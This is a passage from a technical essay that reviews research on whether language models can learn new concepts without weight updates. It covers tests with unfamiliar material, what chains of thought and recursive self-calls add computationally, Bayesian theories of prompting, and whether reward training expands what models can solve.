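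A reader objected that ten years ago, Byrnes's reasoning would have seemed to rule out a model that could do eight hours of programming in an unfamiliar codebase. Byrnes replied that a person who had read two billion lines of code could do that work without learning anything new. That may well be true, but it makes his view hard to test, because he can attribute almost any success to pretraining. A fair test needs material that pretraining did not cover.

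### Tests with unfamiliar material

Byrnes says nobody has run the linear algebra experiment. The closest experiment so far used programming. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained models on English text from before 1931, when there were no digital computers, then showed them a few Python functions and asked for new ones. Given 100 attempts at each problem, the models solved a few of them. Every correct program was either a single line or a small change to one of the examples. In one case, the prompt included a function that moved each letter five places forward in the alphabet, and the model changed a plus sign to a minus to write the function that moves them back.

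The models did far worse than models of the same design trained on web text, though their scores rose slowly with scale. This fits Byrnes's prediction, but it is weak evidence about current models. The largest one tested had only 13 billion weights and was given a few examples instead of a textbook. Its training text also came from poor scans. In a separate experiment, Levine and colleagues found that models learned only 70% as efficiently from even cleaned-up scans as from text typed out by people.

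*CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested much stronger models. Experts wrote 500 contexts containing knowledge that was invented, altered or too obscure to appear much in pretraining, such as the legal system of a fictional country or a new programming language. The models had to use these contexts to solve 1,899 tasks. GPT-5.1 did best of the ten models, solving 23.7% of the tasks. Without the contexts, the success rate fell below 1%.

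Some of the detailed results support Byrnes's view. Most models solved fewer than 15% of the tasks about new mathematical formalisms, which are the closest to his textbook. They averaged 11.8% on tasks that required them to discover a pattern in data or work within a simulated environment. Raising GPT-5.1's reasoning effort from low to high added only 2.5 points.

However, the marking was strict, since an answer had to meet every requirement, and tasks had an average of 16.6. If the requirements were independent, a model that met 92% of them would complete only about a quarter of such tasks. Many failures also had little to do with difficult concepts. Of GPT-5.1's failed answers, 55% ignored something in the context and 35% broke a formatting instruction. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) traced 95.5% of the requirements it examined to something in the task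 or its context, usually an explicit statement. Yet the twelve methods it tested for helping models use that text did little better than giving them all of it.

The results show that frozen models can apply some new knowledge from the prompt. But a fictional legal system still has courts, precedents and penalties, which the models learned about in pretraining, so the material is more familiar to them than Byrnes's unknown science would be. The test also dates from February 2026, and GPT-5.1 is no longer a leading model.

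Training can improve this ability too. In *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026), researchers trained a model on altered versions of public documents. Its accuracy on the CL-bench tasks that used public documents rose from 9.0% to 14.1%, and it improved more on the fictional contexts, which looked nothing like its training data. This supports the readers who thought training could make a model better at learning from text, though these tasks are very different from years of research in a new field.

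### Less forgetting, but little building on the past

Andrew Lampinen, who compares learning in people and machines, makes a more moderate case in *What are the real problems of continual learning?* He thinks researchers spent too long on catastrophic forgetting, which is much less severe in large pretrained models. Developers train these models in stages on very different kinds of data, which could not work if each stage erased what the model learned in the one before. Wider networks forget less, partly because the updates for different tasks interfere less. Pretrained networks forget less than those trained from scratch, and their advantage grows with size. When a network seems to have lost an ability, its earlier layers often retain the relevant information, and researchers can restore the ability fairly easily by retraining the output layers.

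Lampinen sees cumulative learning as the weak point. A mathematician who has learned hundreds of concepts picks up the next one faster, and may understand the old ones better as a result. A language model can often learn a new task in context, but developers have no general method for carrying what it learned into later tasks. Notes and retrieved documents take up space in the context window, and nobody can train a model on every conversation it has.

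Lampinen sees two possibilities. Developers may only need to combine existing methods, by letting a model write notes, look things up and later train on the results. In that case the main obstacles are cost and engineering, and costs should fall as smaller models become more capable. Alternatively, developers may have to remove the sharp boundary between context and weights. Brains have no such boundary, since connections between neurons change on every timescale from milliseconds to a lifetime. Unlike Byrnes, Lampinen leaves open whether notes and training together would be enough. He also points out that continual learning may not be necessary for any particular goal, because models have already produced new insights without it.

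### Summaries against overnight training

In *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment*, Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues (2026) tested one way to carry knowledge from the context into the weights. They had Claude Sonnet 4 write ten conversations of 50,000 to 65,000 tokens each between a programmer and an assistant, and prepare 1,146 questions about them. Most questions were about facts of the project, and the rest were about the user's preferences or corrections to the assistant's mistakes.

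Coding assistants commonly replace a conversation with a summary when it outgrows the context window. The researchers imitated this by cutting the text to a sixth of its length and adding a new conversation of about 60,000 tokens on the same project. After three rounds, they asked Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, about the original conversation.

For the alternative, Claude Sonnet 4 extracted facts from the original conversation and its three continuations, and wrote about 20 short practice dialogues for each fact. The researchers trained a LoRA on these dialogues, about 18,000 for each project, and asked the trained model the same questions with nothing else in the context.

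| Correct answers | Preferences | Corrections | Project facts | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing in context, no training | 31.8% | 9.1% | 7.7% | 11.8% |
| Summary after three rounds | 62.0% | 36.3% | 31.5% | 36.8% |
| Trained into the weights | 94.3% | 74.6% | 78.2% | 80.4% |
| Whole original conversation in context | 91.1% | 93.0% | 89.3% | 90.1% |

Most of the loss from summarising came in the first round, when accuracy dropped from 90.1% to 43.2%. Training preserved more than twice as much as the summaries did, and for preferences it even did better than keeping the full conversation in context. The questions, however, covered only particular facts and rules, which Byrnes would call information. The experiment therefore shows that weights can retain information better than repeated summaries can, but it does not test his claim about new concepts.

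Repeated summarising is also a weak baseline. The extraction step produced about 920 facts per project. At 40 tokens each, they would take up about 37,000 tokens, less than the original conversation, so the model could have read the whole list. Dennis and colleagues did not try this or compare training with a searchable set of notes.

Accuracy after training stayed between 80% and 82% as the history grew, but the researchers trained a fresh LoRA on the whole history each time, so they did not test whether one night's update would damage the last. This method also takes longer as conversations accumulate. Training on four conversations took 1.5 hours on a datacenter processor. If the time grows in proportion, 200 conversations would take 75 hours, too long for one night. The researchers also did not measure whether the model lost general abilities or became less likely to refuse harmful requests.

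They warn that training can put a conversation's mistakes into the weights, and this happens in one of their own examples. One of the corrections they show is a lesson that Python's standard library has no function called `hmac.new()`, when in fact it does. If the lesson had been in a file of notes, a programmer could have spotted that line and deleted it.

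## The view that feeding outputs back extends what a model can compute

Theorists have proved that a transformer that writes intermediate steps can solve problems that, as far as anyone knows, no transformer can solve in one forward pass. If it can also call fresh copies of itself, it can solve more problems with the same context window. Byrnes thinks that letting a frozen model write thousands of extra tokens changes nothing essential about what it can learn. These results do not contradict him, because they are about what some setting of the weights could do, and his prediction is about trained models.

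### One pass through the layers

A forward pass takes the same number of sequential steps whether the question is easy or hard. In each layer, the network updates the numbers for every token, using the previous layer's results for that token and earlier tokens. A longer prompt gives each layer more tokens to process in parallel, but it does not add layers.

At Google DeepMind, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, counted more finely, breaking the layers down into additions, multiplications and other simple operations on one or two numbers. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, the longest sequence of operations that have to follow one another is at most

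$$11{,}322 + 20 \log_2 T$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens in the context. The second term is there because adding up $T$ numbers two at a time takes $\log_2 T$ rounds. At 131,072 tokens the total is 11,662, and doubling the context adds only 20. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) gives a bound of 21,235 for the newer Gemma 4 26B A4B at 256,000 tokens. A cleverer arrangement might compute the same function in fewer steps, so these figures are upper limits.

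Complexity theorists compare a forward pass to a circuit, a network of simple gates in which signals travel only forwards. The class TC0 contains the problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of gate layers, however long the input is. The number of gates may grow at most polynomially with the input's length. Besides AND, OR and NOT gates, the circuit may use majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1. A gate can take any number of inputs.

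*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys results showing that single-pass transformers lie within TC0. The usual proof builds a small circuit for each operation in a layer and joins these circuits. Since the number of layers is fixed, the depth of the whole circuit is fixed too. The result assumes that the number of bits in each stored number grows with the logarithm of the input length. If the number of bits stays constant, transformers fall into a smaller class, AC0, which has no majority gates. Circuits in AC0 cannot tell whether a long string of bits contains an even number of 1s, as *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) points out.

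TC0 includes many tasks, such as multiplication, division and sorting. The shop's twelve orders are also an easy case, because the network can check them in parallel and majority gates are well suited to counting. A model that answers in one pass may still get the total wrong, but not for lack of depth. Depth matters when each step needs the result of the previous one.

### Five cups and eight swaps

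Suppose a ball is under the first of five cups, and somebody swaps the cups in pairs and calls out each swap.

| Swap | 1 and 3 | 2 and 5 | 3 and 4 | 1 and 2 | 4 and 5 | 2 and 3 | 1 and 5 | 1 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball is now under cup | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 4 |

A model that writes out the bottom row needs only the last number it wrote and the next swap to produce the next number, so the work per step does not grow with the number of swaps.

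In one pass, the network has to compute the last number without writing the earlier ones. It can save rounds by combining neighbouring swaps. The first two swaps together move the contents of cups 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 to cups 3, 5, 1, 4 and 2, respectively. The next two move the contents of cups 1 to 5 to cups 2, 1, 4, 3 and 5. Combined, the first four swaps move them to cups 4, 5, 2, 3 and 1. The last four swaps give 5, 3, 2, 4 and 1. The first four swaps therefore take the ball from cup 1 to cup 4, and the last four leave it there.

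This takes three rounds instead of eight, but the network has to work out the moves for all five cups because it has not yet determined which one will hold the ball. By the same method, a thousand swaps take ten rounds and a million take twenty. The number of rounds grows slowly with the number of swaps, while the number of layers stays fixed.

Nobody has found a way to track the five cups in a fixed number of rounds. In 1986 David Barrington proved that tracking rearrangements of five objects is as hard as any problem in NC1, the class of problems that circuits with two-input gates can solve in a number of rounds proportional to the logarithm of the input length. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) applies this result to transformers. If a TC0 circuit could track the five cups, TC0 would contain all of NC1,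 which most theorists believe it does not. The argument needs at least five cups, because TC0 circuits can track four. *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?* (2026) extends the hardness result to cups filmed on video.

Li and colleagues trained small transformers to track the positions of five objects. Without a chain, the models mostly got about 20% right, about the same as guessing. A chain might have helped just by providing more training data, so the researchers also trained one-pass models on all the intermediate positions. Those models still did much worse than models that wrote the positions out, especially when they had few layers.

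*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tests how far a model can get in one pass. It uses a similar task, in which each move is one of 60 rearrangements of five objects and the model has to name the final arrangement. In one pass, networks with 2, 4 and 8 layers could follow about 8, 30 and 110 moves, respectively. Models that wrote down the arrangement after each move were right every time, at all lengths tested up to 128 moves. When the researchers replaced the finished chain of arrangements with filler, accuracy fell to about 1 in 60, the rate expected from guessing. The comparison task amounts to moving a hand around a clock face with 60 positions. The order of the moves doesn't matter there, so a network can add them up, and the models managed 128 moves without a chain.

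A written token helps because it carries a result back to the first layer. According to Li and colleagues, this is why replacing the reasoning with a row of dots, which carry no result, did not help the models that Wei and colleagues tested.

Large models are much less reliable when the 60-arrangement task is given in words. With its full chain, Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, solved 62% of problems with four moves and 29% of those with eight. Without a chain, no Qwen3 model that He and colleagues tried solved more than 3%. They take this as agreeing with the theory, but lack of depth is unlikely to explain it. A two-layer network can learn to follow eight moves, and the Qwen3 models without a chain did just as badly on the clock task, which one pass can solve.

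The same study has better evidence that the content of a chain matters in ordinary problems. On the 2024 AIME problems, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell by 82 percentage points when filler replaced its reasoning. Shuffling a chain's sentences changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points for any model and test, presumably because the model could still find the sentence with the answer.

### How many written steps are enough

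How much a chain adds depends on how its length grows with the input. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, proved limits in both directions:

$$\mathrm{TIME}(t) \subseteq \mathrm{CoT}(t) \subseteq \mathrm{SPACE}(t + \log n) \,\cap\, \widetilde{\mathrm{TIME}}(t^2 + n^2)$$

Here $n$ is the length of the input and $t$ is the number of steps the transformer writes, which may depend on $n$. CoT($t$) is the set of problems that some transformer can solve with $t$ steps. TIME and SPACE are the sets of problems that a Turing machine can solve within the given time or memory, up to a constant factor. A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer, which moves a head along a tape and reads or writes one symbol at a time. The tilde means the bound also ignores logarithmic factors.

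The left half of the formula means that a transformer can imitate $t$ steps of a Turing machine by writing $t$ tokens. Each token records what the machine did at one step: its new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction its head moved. This chain of tokens replaces the tape. To read the current symbol, the network adds up the recorded moves to locate the head, looks for the last time the head was there, and takes the symbol written then. The right half limits what the transformer can do, and it holds because an ordinary computer can run the transformer.

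| Steps written | Steps for an input of 1,000 tokens | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|---|
| $\log_2 n$ | 10 | Still only problems in TC0 |
| $n$ | 1,000 | Everything a machine with a fixed number of states can do, including the five cups, but nothing that needs much more than $n^2$ time |
| Any polynomial in $n$ | 1 million for $n^2$ | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

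Merrill and Sabharwal showed that a logarithmic number of steps adds little, and Li and colleagues narrowed the limit to the TC0 in the table. Ten steps with two possible tokens each allow only 1,024 chains. A circuit can check all of them in parallel and keep the one in which every token is what the network would have produced, so it doesn't need to run the steps in order. A thousand steps allow far too many chains for this.

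The positive results require some idealised features. Merrill and Sabharwal assume that precision grows with the logarithm of the total length, that attention is shared equally among the highest-scoring tokens, that a token attends only to earlier tokens, not to itself, and that each layer can normalise a chosen part of its numbers instead of all of them. The upper limits do not depend on the last three. Li and colleagues need only a constant number of bits per number, and prove that $T$ written steps can imitate any circuit with $T$ gates, where each token is the output of one gate. But their theorem allows a different network for each input length. More recent work cited by Kolaitis and Sengupta shows that, with ordinary softmax attention and logarithmic precision, a chain of unlimited length can imitate any Turing machine.

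Nobody has proved that hard problems need a chain, because it is still unknown whether TC0 contains every problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time. If it did, circuits of fixed depth could solve any problem that a chain of polynomial length can solve, though few theorists expect this.

A majority vote over many short chains does not make up for the lack of a long one. In *Let Me Think!*, Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) studied the problem of finding which of two points in a network is connected to a starting point. If each chain has a fixed length, a majority vote over any polynomial number of chains is still a TC0 computation. Under a standard assumption, such a vote does barely better than chance on large networks, while one chain of polynomial length always finds the answer.

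They also studied a simplified model in which the only way to learn about the network is to look up one point's neighbours at a time. If the network consists of two separate paths, each 20 links long, nineteen lookups are enough to find the answer, but with nine or fewer the success rate is exactly one half. This result depends on a simplification of how transformers work, though the researchers saw a similar pattern in tests with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, an open reasoning model.

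### Calling a fresh copy

All the steps of a chain have to fit in the context. For an input of 1,000 tokens, a chain of $n^2$ steps takes a million tokens, and the model has to keep them all in view. Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, reduce this burden with two rules:

- **Call.** When the model writes a question between two special markers, the scaffold sets the current context aside and gives the question to a fresh copy of the model as its whole prompt.
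- **Return.** When the copy writes an answer between another pair of markers, the scaffold deletes the rest of the copy's work, adds the answer to the end of the waiting context and lets the model continue from there.

A copy may call further copies, so a long stack of contexts can be left waiting. The process ends when the first context returns an answer. In one puzzle that Yang and colleagues used, the model must determine whether a group of scientists can decide who joins a project without breaking any of several conditions. The model supposes that Alice joins and passes this case to a fresh copy. That copy may make further suppositions and call more copies, but the first context receives only the word "No". The model then tries the case in which Alice does not join.

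Yang and colleagues measure two kinds of space. Global space is the total length of all the contexts in the stack, and local space is the length of the longest one. Forty contexts of 500 tokens each take up 20,000 tokens of global space but only 500 of local space. The waiting contexts can sit in ordinary storage, so the model's context window only has to be as long as the local space.

Their main theorem is that, if the local space $S$ is at least as large as the input, then

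$$\mathrm{TIME}(2^{O(S)}) \subseteq \mathrm{RM}(O(S))$$

RM is the set of problems that recursive models can solve with that much local space and unlimited depth and running time. An active context of length proportional to $S$ is therefore enough for any problem that a computer can solve in time exponential in $S$. Without recursive calls, a model with the same context cannot solve problems that take much more than $S^2$ time.

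One of their proofs again has the model imitate a Turing machine. To find the machine's state at step $t$, the model calls fresh copies of itself to find the state and the symbol under the head at step $t-1$. Those copies call others for step $t-2$, and so on down to step 0, where the answer is in the input. Each context needs only the input, a step number, a tape position and a few returned answers. A step number of up to a million takes only 20 binary digits, so a short context can support a very long computation.

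### Why summaries fall short

A model can also save room by replacing its earlier reasoning with a summary. It can then run for an exponentially long time, but its memory still has to fit in $S$ tokens, so it can solve only problems that need no more memory than that. Yang and colleagues prove that no other way of managing a single sequence does better.

Game search illustrates the difference between summarizing and recursion. For each move in the line of play it is exploring, the model has to keep track of which alternatives it has not yet tried. A summary has to list them all, and if the line is long enough, the list outgrows the context window. A recursive model keeps each move's alternatives in a separate waiting context, so it can track a far longer line while the active context handles a single position.

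This advantage requires calls nested to any depth. With a fixed number of levels, recursion can solve only the same problems as summarising. A more elaborate scaffold does not help, since Yang and colleagues show that no recursive system with the same local space can exceed the power of the simple call and return rules. When $S$ is a polynomial in the input length, summarising can solve the problems in the class PSPACE, and recursion can solve those in EXPTIME. Theorists widely believe that these classes differ but have not proved it.

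The comparison with summaries also applies only to a model whose only memory is the sequence it is writing. A coding assistant that summarises its conversation and also keeps files on disk has memory outside the sequence, as a recursive model does.

### Logic puzzles and a small Go board

Yang and colleagues tested the method on satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether any choice of true and false values meets a list of conditions. They used supervised fine-tuning to teach Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, a standard search procedure in call and return form. The training problems had at most 30 conditions, and the hard test problems had 31 to 50.

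| Correct answers | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-4o | 69.9% | 55.2% | 48.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 88.0% | 64.8% | 51.4% |
| Recursive model | 98% | 95% | 64% |

The table does not show how much of the improvement came from recursion. The researchers trained their model for this exact task but only prompted the others, and they did not train the small model on the same searches written as one long chain. The result on hard puzzles is above chance but is based on only 100 examples. It is also far from perfect. The search procedure always finds the right answer, so the model must have made mistakes in carrying it out.

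The Go experiment was a fairer comparison. The model had to work out whether the player to move on a four-by-four board could force a win. Yang and colleagues trained the same small network, with 3.18 million weights, on the same game searches in three formats: a single chain, a single sequence in which the model replaced finished reasoning with its result (a method called PENCIL), and a format with calls and returns.

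| | Single chain | PENCIL | Recursive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole search predicted correctly | 73.4% | 71.0% | 91.8% |
| Same, after training only on shorter searches | 1.0% | 5.6% | 38.5% |
| Right winner | 96.9% | 96.5% | 99.2% |
| Right winner, with a valid search | 81.6% | 90.6% | 96.9% |
| Longest active context, in tokens | 16,356 | 595 | 54 |

All three versions usually named the right winner, but on such a small board a model can often do that without searching correctly. The recursive version was much better at the search and needed far less context at a time, but it did not save work overall. On the longer test searches, its contexts totaled 9,876 tokens on average, compared with 6,956 for the single chain.

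The first two rows come from a test in which the network saw the correct earlier text before predicting each token, so one mistake could not cause others. The 38.5% therefore does not measure how often the model would finish a long search unaided. The next two rows come from complete runs, but only on positions like those in training.

### What training finds, and how long it takes

The theorems on chains and recursion show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. One task in He and colleagues' experiments combined clock-like moves with rearrangements of four objects. A circuit of fixed depth can solve it, yet with 128 moves their one-pass models were right only a quarter of the time, because training had found only part of the solution. Similarly, in their chain experiments, models that wrote down only every second arrangement, or fewer, did no better than guessing.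 A network that can follow 30 moves in one pass has enough depth to take two at a time, so training was probably the problem.

Huang and colleagues proved that the usual training method, which adjusts weights step by step, can teach a one-layer transformer to follow rearrangements of five objects with a chain. How well the skill extends to longer lists depends on what the model tracks. If it tracks the whole arrangement, training on short lists also works for much longer ones, because exactly one rearrangement leads from any state to any other. If it tracks a single ball, many rearrangements can take the ball from cup 1 to cup 3, so the network's attention is less sharply focused and it can handle lists only a fixed number of times longer than those in training.

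The researchers could extend the range by having the model write chains for longer lists and then training it on those chains. Each round doubles the list length the model can handle, up to the maximum their setting allows, so ten rounds could extend it about a thousandfold. In this case the model needs further changes to its weights before it can make full use of chaining.

Running time is a more serious limit for recursion. In the Turing machine construction, different copies compute the same answers repeatedly, and the number of calls can grow as fast as $4^T$ for a computation of $T$ steps. For just 20 steps, that is about a trillion calls. A scaffold that stored each answer would need fewer than a thousand, but storing answers is not part of the basic model. Even with storage, a computation that takes time exponential in the context is usually impractical. When $S$ is only 100, $2^S$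 is about $10^{30}$ steps.

Recursion does not shorten the input either, so the theorem requires an active context at least that long. The model must read any passage that the answer depends on. If the document is too long for the window, something must first find that passage, and the Recursive Language Models scaffold addresses this problem. The theorems also assume that every step is correct, but a real model's mistakes can accumulate over a long chain.

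### A chain cannot reveal a missing swap

Suppose the person calling out the swaps skips one. A model could write a million tokens and still be unable to determine where the ball is. Merrill and Sabharwal define each new token as a function of the tokens before it, so the prompt and the weights determine the whole chain. Real models usually sample tokens at random, but random numbers contain no information about the missing swap.

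The data processing inequality, a basic result of information theory, makes the point general. Let $W$ be any fact about the world, $c$ the prompt, $\theta$ the weights and $y$ everything the model writes. If nothing from outside enters during the chain, then

$$I(W; y) \le I(W; c, \theta)$$

where $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The output cannot reveal more about $W$ than the prompt and the weights already do. Recursive calls do not change this, since a fresh copy has the same weights and receives only text that the model wrote.

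Models can do a lot of useful work within this limit. The rules of Go determine who wins from a given position, and the axioms of arithmetic determine whether a number is prime, but people and models still need long computations to find out. Models with good enough weights could therefore keep proving new theorems in Byrnes's sealed datacenter, but they could not discover the result of an experiment outside unless it followed from information they already had.

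Tool results ($o_k$ in the earlier notation) can supply missing information. So can a call to a different model, because that model's weights may hold facts from other training data.

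## Do prompts and further training add abilities or bring out existing ones?

Pretraining uses far more text than any prompt or later round of training, so most of a model's abilities may well come from it. Prompts and fine-tuning would then mainly select among existing abilities. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for this view. The researchers compared Qwen3-4B-Base, a small pretrained model from Alibaba, with a version they had put through reward training. The trained version consistently began its answers to competition problems with "Alright". When the researchers made the base model start with that word and then continue on its own, its accuracy rose from 10.0% to 13.2%, about a third of the gain from reward training. The word contains no mathematics, so the ability behind the extra right answers must have come from pretraining.

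Fine-tuning can add facts missing from the pretraining data, such as the contents of a company's documents. It is harder to tell whether fine-tuning or a prompt can add a skill.

### A prompt as evidence

In the discussion of Byrnes's essay, one reader raised the conjecture that in-context learning approximates Bayesian inference. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, work out what would follow for prompts. They treat pretraining text as the output of many tasks, where a task is any process that produces sequences of tokens with certain probabilities. Let $\tau$ stand for a task and $P(\tau)$ for how common it is in pretraining. A predictor that does not know which task produced a text $x$ can do no better, on average, than the mixture

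$$\xi(x) = \int P(x \mid \tau)\, P(\tau)\, d\tau$$

Pretraining lowers the loss, and the loss is lowest when the network's probabilities equal $\xi$. A network that has learned perfectly therefore predicts each next token by

$$\xi(x_n \mid x_{<n}) = \int P(x_n \mid x_{<n}, \tau)\, P(\tau \mid x_{<n})\, d\tau$$

The last factor is the posterior, the probability of each task given the text so far. By Bayes' rule, it is proportional to $P(x_{<n} \mid \tau)\,P(\tau)$. Adding a prompt gives more weight to tasks that were likely to produce such a text and less to the others. Each task's prediction stays the same, so in this theory a prompt can only select among existing tasks.

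A prompt can be optimal if the target is a single task that pretraining covered:

$$P^{\text{target}}(\tau) = \delta(\tau = \tau^*) \quad \text{and} \quad P(\tau^*) > 0$$

The $\delta$ means that all the probability lies on one task, $\tau^*$. In that case, some sufficiently long prompt will concentrate the posterior on $\tau^*$, and the model will then predict as well as if it had been given the task.

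Prompts may fail when the target is a mixture of tasks, because more evidence usually makes the posterior concentrate on one of them. They may also fail when the target requires behaviour unlike that of any pretraining task.

### One coin or two

Genewein and colleagues tested the theory on coin flips, where they could calculate the ideal prediction exactly. They trained small networks on sequences of 100 flips. For each sequence, a program drew the coin's bias, its probability of heads, uniformly between 0 and 1. After $h$ heads in $n$ flips, the ideal predictor gives the next flip a probability of heads of

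$$\frac{h+1}{n+2}$$

Suppose the target is a single coin that lands heads with probability 0.2. A prompt of three tails gives the right first prediction, 1/5, but a single head then moves the prediction to 2/6, or 0.33. A prompt with 19 heads in 98 flips also gives 0.2, and a further head moves the prediction only to 21/101, or 0.208. A long enough prompt keeps the predictions as close to 0.2 as required.

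Now suppose that each sequence comes from one of two equally likely coins, with biases of 0.2 and 0.8. After one head, the 0.8 coin is four times as probable as the other, so the next flip should be heads with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. A prompt of five heads and five tails gives the right prediction at first, 0.5. But after one further head the model predicts 7/13, about 0.54, because ten balanced flips are evidence for a fair coin. Leaving out the prompt doesn't make the predictions right either.

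| Flips seen after the prompt | Two-coin target | No prompt | Balanced ten-flip prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| One head | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| Ten heads | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.73 |

No sequence of flips can do better in the long run. If pretraining spread the biases uniformly, the posterior always has a single peak, but matching the target requires two.

The researchers compared text prompts with soft prompts and with changes to the weights. A soft prompt is a short series of number vectors that takes the place of words. Training finds these vectors the same way it finds weights, but leaves the weights fixed. For the single coin, a soft prompt of six vectors made the network's predictions optimal, while none of the 64 possible prompts of six flips did. Most ways of changing the weights also worked well. For the two coins, no prompt of either kind reached the optimum,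 not even a soft prompt of 25 vectors, but full fine-tuning and LoRA did.

Soft prompts do not fit the theory perfectly, since they put the network into states that no real text produces. They even worked fairly well on a transformer with random weights. One soft prompt led this untrained network to make almost optimal predictions for the two-coin target, and another did the same for coins with uniformly random biases. The predictions stayed good for 50 flips, the length used in tuning, and then quickly got worse. These soft prompts cannot have been selecting a task learned in pretraining, because the network had not been pretrained.

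The limit on mixtures also depends on what pretraining covered. If every coin in pretraining had a bias of either 1/3 or 2/3, a prompt with equal numbers of heads and tails would leave both biases possible. Genewein and colleagues also describe an idealised predictor that treats its prompt as a program and can take on any mixture the program specifies. They call this construction artificial, but an English instruction may do something similar. A language model has been trained on many texts that describe an uncertain situation and then reason about it, so a user can write that the coin has a bias of either 0.2 or 0.8. The limit probably matters more for prompts made of examples than for instructions.

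Byrnes's objection to the theory is that Bayesian inference can only choose among hypotheses the learner already has. But the range of hypotheses may be very wide, because a "task" in the mixture can be a complicated algorithm, including one that learns. Genewein and colleagues say that for large models it may be hard to tell what counts as substantially new. The results from the coin networks therefore support the theory where researchers control pretraining, but they cannot show how far a large model's abilities extend.

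### Text prompts that are too short or too long

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) proved limits on text prompts in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, without assuming that the model is Bayesian. Finding the best prompt of a reasonable length for a fixed model is NP-hard, meaning no known method is fast in every case. Even deciding whether a good enough prompt exists for a single question and answer is NP-hard. These results apply to the worst case, and people often find useful prompts quickly.

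Some tasks have no good prompt, and the simplest reason is that there are too few short prompts. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are about $10^{50}$ prompts of ten tokens but $10^{100}$ answers of twenty, so most answers cannot have a prompt of their own. Yu and colleagues also prove that if the answer is much longer than the prompt, the prompt barely changes the average loss per token.

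The theorem is about how well a model predicts each token of a given answer when all the earlier tokens are already correct. When a model writes its own answer, a different first sentence can change everything that follows. So a short prompt can matter a great deal, provided the model can do the rest itself. This is how the one word "Alright" could improve answers thousands of tokens long without contradicting the theorem.

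Very long prompts have the opposite problem. If the prompt is long enough, the model gives nearly the same answer to any two questions that have the same length and end in the same token, because the question receives too small a share of the network's attention. A theorem shows that such a length exists for every transformer, but it does not show that current context windows reach it. Prompts whose length is proportional to the answer's can avoid both problems, at least in some transformers.

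Yu and colleagues also calculate how many test questions it takes to show that a prompt will work on new ones. For a 100-token prompt and the same vocabulary, their formula requires about 940,000 questions, more than anyone uses, to guarantee with 95% confidence that the share the prompt handles well will change by at most ten percentage points on new questions. The number is so large because the guarantee covers a search through every possible string of tokens. A person choosing among ten sensible instructions needs far fewer questions. An automatic search for odd but effective strings is more likely to find one that works only on the test questions.

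What a soft prompt can do is also limited by the model's weights. In *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning*, Wang, Chauhan and colleagues (2023) showed how to build a transformer that, given the right soft prompt, can approximate any function that does not change too abruptly. But they also proved that, for an ordinary one-layer transformer, there are simple datasets that no soft prompt, however long, can make it reproduce.

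### Counting the problems a model can solve

Reward training does change the weights, so the Bayesian argument does not limit it. The case that it also selects among existing abilities rests on experiments. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, started the current dispute by giving base models many attempts at each problem. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is

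$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts solves a problem, averaged over all problems. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@k for a large $k$ measures coverage, the share of problems the model can solve within $k$ attempts.

Reward training can raise a model's accuracy on a single attempt while reducing the number of problems it can solve in many attempts. For example, on a test with two problems, a base model might solve one 30% of the time and the other 2% of the time. If reward training changes these rates to 90% and zero, average accuracy rises from 16% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model still solves only one.

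Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one or a few attempts, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, a base model with 32 billion weights led its trained version by about nine points at 128 attempts. The base models also gave fairly high probability to the trained models' solutions. Six methods of reward training produced similar results.

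Lucky guesses could explain some of the base models' success, so the researchers read the models' reasoning on the hardest problems the models had solved. They found at least one correct solution with valid reasoning for 24 of 25 school word problems and for five of six problems from the harder AIME competition. Guessing is even less likely to explain success in programming, where an answer has to pass a series of tests.

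They concluded that reward training made models more likely to find solutions they could already produce, and sometimes left them unable to find others. Distillation from a stronger model, by contrast, expanded the range of problems a model could solve. They attributed the limits of reward training to the methods of the time, and thought that longer training or more interaction with an environment might overcome them.

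Reward training can build skills from nothing in other settings, as it did for AlphaZero, which started with random weights. But when a program plays a board game against itself, one side usually wins, so even random play produces something to reinforce. On a hard mathematics problem, every attempt may fail, which leaves nothing to reinforce.

### Borrowing one token in twenty-five

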